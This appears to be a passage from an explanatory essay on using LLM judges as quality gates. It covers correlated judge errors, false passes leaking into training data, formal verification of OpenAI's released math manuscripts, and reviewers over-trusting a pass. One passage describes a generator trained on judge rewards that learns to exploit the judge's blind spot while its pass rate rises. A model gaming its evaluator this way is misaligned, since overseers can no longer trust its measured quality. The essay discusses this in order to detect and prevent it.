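When Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar, the correlation (ρ) was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by about eight points on LLMBar, while the beta-binomial model's predictions were off by less than one. Some of that close fit was inevitable because the researchers estimated ρ from the same votes the model predicted.

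Using different models helps, but less than a team might expect. Three other studies measured how often different judges make the same mistakes:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another.
- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open-weight models with frontier models on pairs of answers.
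- *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping.

They summarise the results as an effective number of judges, K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ), where K is the actual number.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
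| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. In two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

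Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed and counted the majority's answer as correct. But the effective number was also 2.0 on RewardBench, where the judges were much more accurate, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole result.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the frontier models from three companies were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At those accuracies, two judges would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs instead of 0.6%, so most of one judge's errors would also be errors for another. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. Adding the small models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges to 3.8, but on RewardBench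 the three frontier models alone were more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%. The small models' own mistakes offset some of the benefit of their independence.

A panel can still be worth having, as in *SynthAVE*, where the panel did better than every individual judge in it. For a gate, though, it matters most whether the judges pass the same invalid outputs, and the average correlation mixes those errors with wrong rejections. If 14 judges each passed 80% of invalid outputs independently, they would unanimously pass about 4% of the invalid outputs, but the 14 judges of student feedback unanimously passed more than a quarter.

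The correlation between judges' votes can fall as the panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues simulated judges failing together by reversing the correct labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias already favoured the other answer. With 20% of labels reversed, 21% of the pairs that passed were wrong, even when three-quarters of the judges had to agree. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would normally suggest that the judges were more independent. A team therefore needs some labelled outputs to find out whether its judges share a blind spot.

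### False passes in training data

Teams often use a gate to select training data. Without a gate, 7.5% of the outputs in the 1,000-output example would be wrong. Filtering with the example judge lowers that to 6% but also removes 37 good outputs. The remaining errors are the ones this judge misses rather than a random sample of the generator's mistakes, and they make up a larger share of the filtered data than of the original outputs. If the team trains a new model on this data and tests it with the same judge, the judge will probably miss those errors again.

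Hossain and colleagues looked for this effect by training small models on pairs that had passed a consensus filter. Once the simulated contamination reached 20%, the trained model favoured the better answer by a smaller margin on new pairs, though its accuracy in picking that answer didn't clearly change. The result shows that wrong labels can survive a filter and affect training, but the models had only 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how much harm those labels would do to a large model.

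The problem is worse when the generator trains on the judge's verdicts as a reward, because training then favours whatever the judge passes, including any faults it can't detect. The earlier judge learned from its labellers to pass any comment with a tidy block of code, but otherwise catches every fault. If 20% of the generator's invalid comments contain such a block, the judge's TNR is 80%. If training raises that share to 60%, the TNR falls to 40%, even though the judge hasn't changed. If half of all comments are invalid, the share of passed comments that are invalid rises from 17% to 38%.

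During this change, the pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, which looks like progress. A team can detect the problem by having people or tests check a fresh random sample of passes at intervals during training. In this example, running the code would help, but having the same labellers check the sample wouldn't, because the judge learned its blind spot from them.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Sometimes no available reviewer can quickly tell whether an output is right. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on about 4,000 problems. In February, OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that research-level proofs like these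 are hard to verify without expert review.

A program can do much of that review for some of the manuscripts. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

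OpenAI withdrew three preprints within 24 hours of releasing 722 manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The cause was a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, claims, assumptions and citations.

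Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts don't establish an error rate of 0.4%, because experts had not checked most of the manuscripts in a day. The right denominator is the number they had checked carefully, which nobody seems to have published. The manuscripts also aren't 722 independent tests of the model, since one mistake can affect a whole family. A better estimate would come from having specialists check a random sample of the families without Lean proofs. If all 60 families in such a sample were correct, the error rate among the rest would probably be below 5%.

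Checking the manuscripts would take a lot of expert time. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae also reports that one mathematician couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

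A Lean check establishes that a formal statement follows from its stated assumptions, but not that the statement matches the claim in the manuscript, or that the result is new or important. A proof about all even numbers could pass the check while the paper claimed the result for all whole numbers. Someone still has to compare the two statements, but that is usually much quicker than checking a long proof.

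Checking a proof also cannot confirm how the model produced it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland as saying that claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt should count as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

The release suggests how to handle output that reviewers can't keep up with, though it doesn't test a particular judge. Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. A gate can make the same distinction by labelling each result as formally checked, checked by an expert or unchecked, instead of giving them all the same pass. Infobae notes that OpenAI did say the results were at different stages of verification, but a general warning doesn't help a reader who sees a single manuscript without it.

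Research outside mathematics often has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis et al. (2026) gave agents questions from unpublished research and asked the researchers who had done that work to review the results. The agents completed the engineering, but the reviewers rejected the research in both case studies. A gate that checked only whether the code ran would probably have passed the agents' work. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and few projects have reviewers who have already spent months on the same question.

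### Relying on a pass that nobody can check

A pass can also make people less careful. Suppose a reviewer reads all 1,000 outputs in the example and finds 60% of the 75 faults, leaving 30. A team then adds the example judge, and the reviewer reads only the 56 outputs it rejects. The gate now releases 56 faulty outputs, nearly twice as many as before.

Having the reviewer also read the outputs that the judge passed doesn't fully solve this if the reviewer trusts the judge's verdict. If the reviewer finds only 40% of the faults in those outputs, about 34 faulty outputs remain, still more than without the gate. These percentages are invented, and a team would have to measure how much less its own reviewers catch when they see a pass, for example by giving them the same faulty outputs with and without the verdict.

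If no reviewer can tell valid outputs from invalid ones, the team has no ground truth. It can't calculate the judge's TPR or TNR on that work, so it can't correct the pass rate, certify the generator or set a threshold by selective evaluation. The team can still seed errors to test whether the judge catches known kinds of fault. It can also use results from easier work, but those are likely to be too optimistic.

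A reviewer who can't assess a long argument may still be able to check one of its steps, rerun an experiment or test a prediction. If none of these is possible, the accurate verdict is "unresolved", and whether to release the output depends on how bad an undetected error would be. An unverified proof on a website does little damage as long as readers know it is unverified, but an unverified drug dose could harm a patient.

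### The case for using a gate

Without a gate, outputs often get no review at all. A team can also measure a judge's mistakes more easily than a human reviewer's. A judge can process thousands of labelled outputs in a few hours, and the team can repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

Gates are most useful for reducing the number of outputs that people have to read. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidate solutions, of which 100 are valid. The stronger judge would pass 85 of the valid ones and 117 of the others. A reviewer would read 202 candidates instead of 1,000 and miss 15 valid ones. The false passes do little harm here because the reviewer makes the final decision. The example judge would pass 771 candidates, which would save much less work.

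The best gates can run the output or check it formally. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) had agents look for Lean proofs of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their most capable agent solved 9 of 353. A gate of this kind rejects everything it can't verify, so it may reject many correct ideas that the agent failed to formalise. But the agent can make any number of attempts, because resubmitting a wrong proof doesn't make it more likely to pass.

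Ordinary software tests give weaker protection, since a program can pass every test and still fail on a case they don't cover. Judges and fixed rules worked well together in the simulated hospital. A sensible gate likewise uses a program for every question a program can settle, uses the judge for the rest, and keeps a separate record of which one approved each output.
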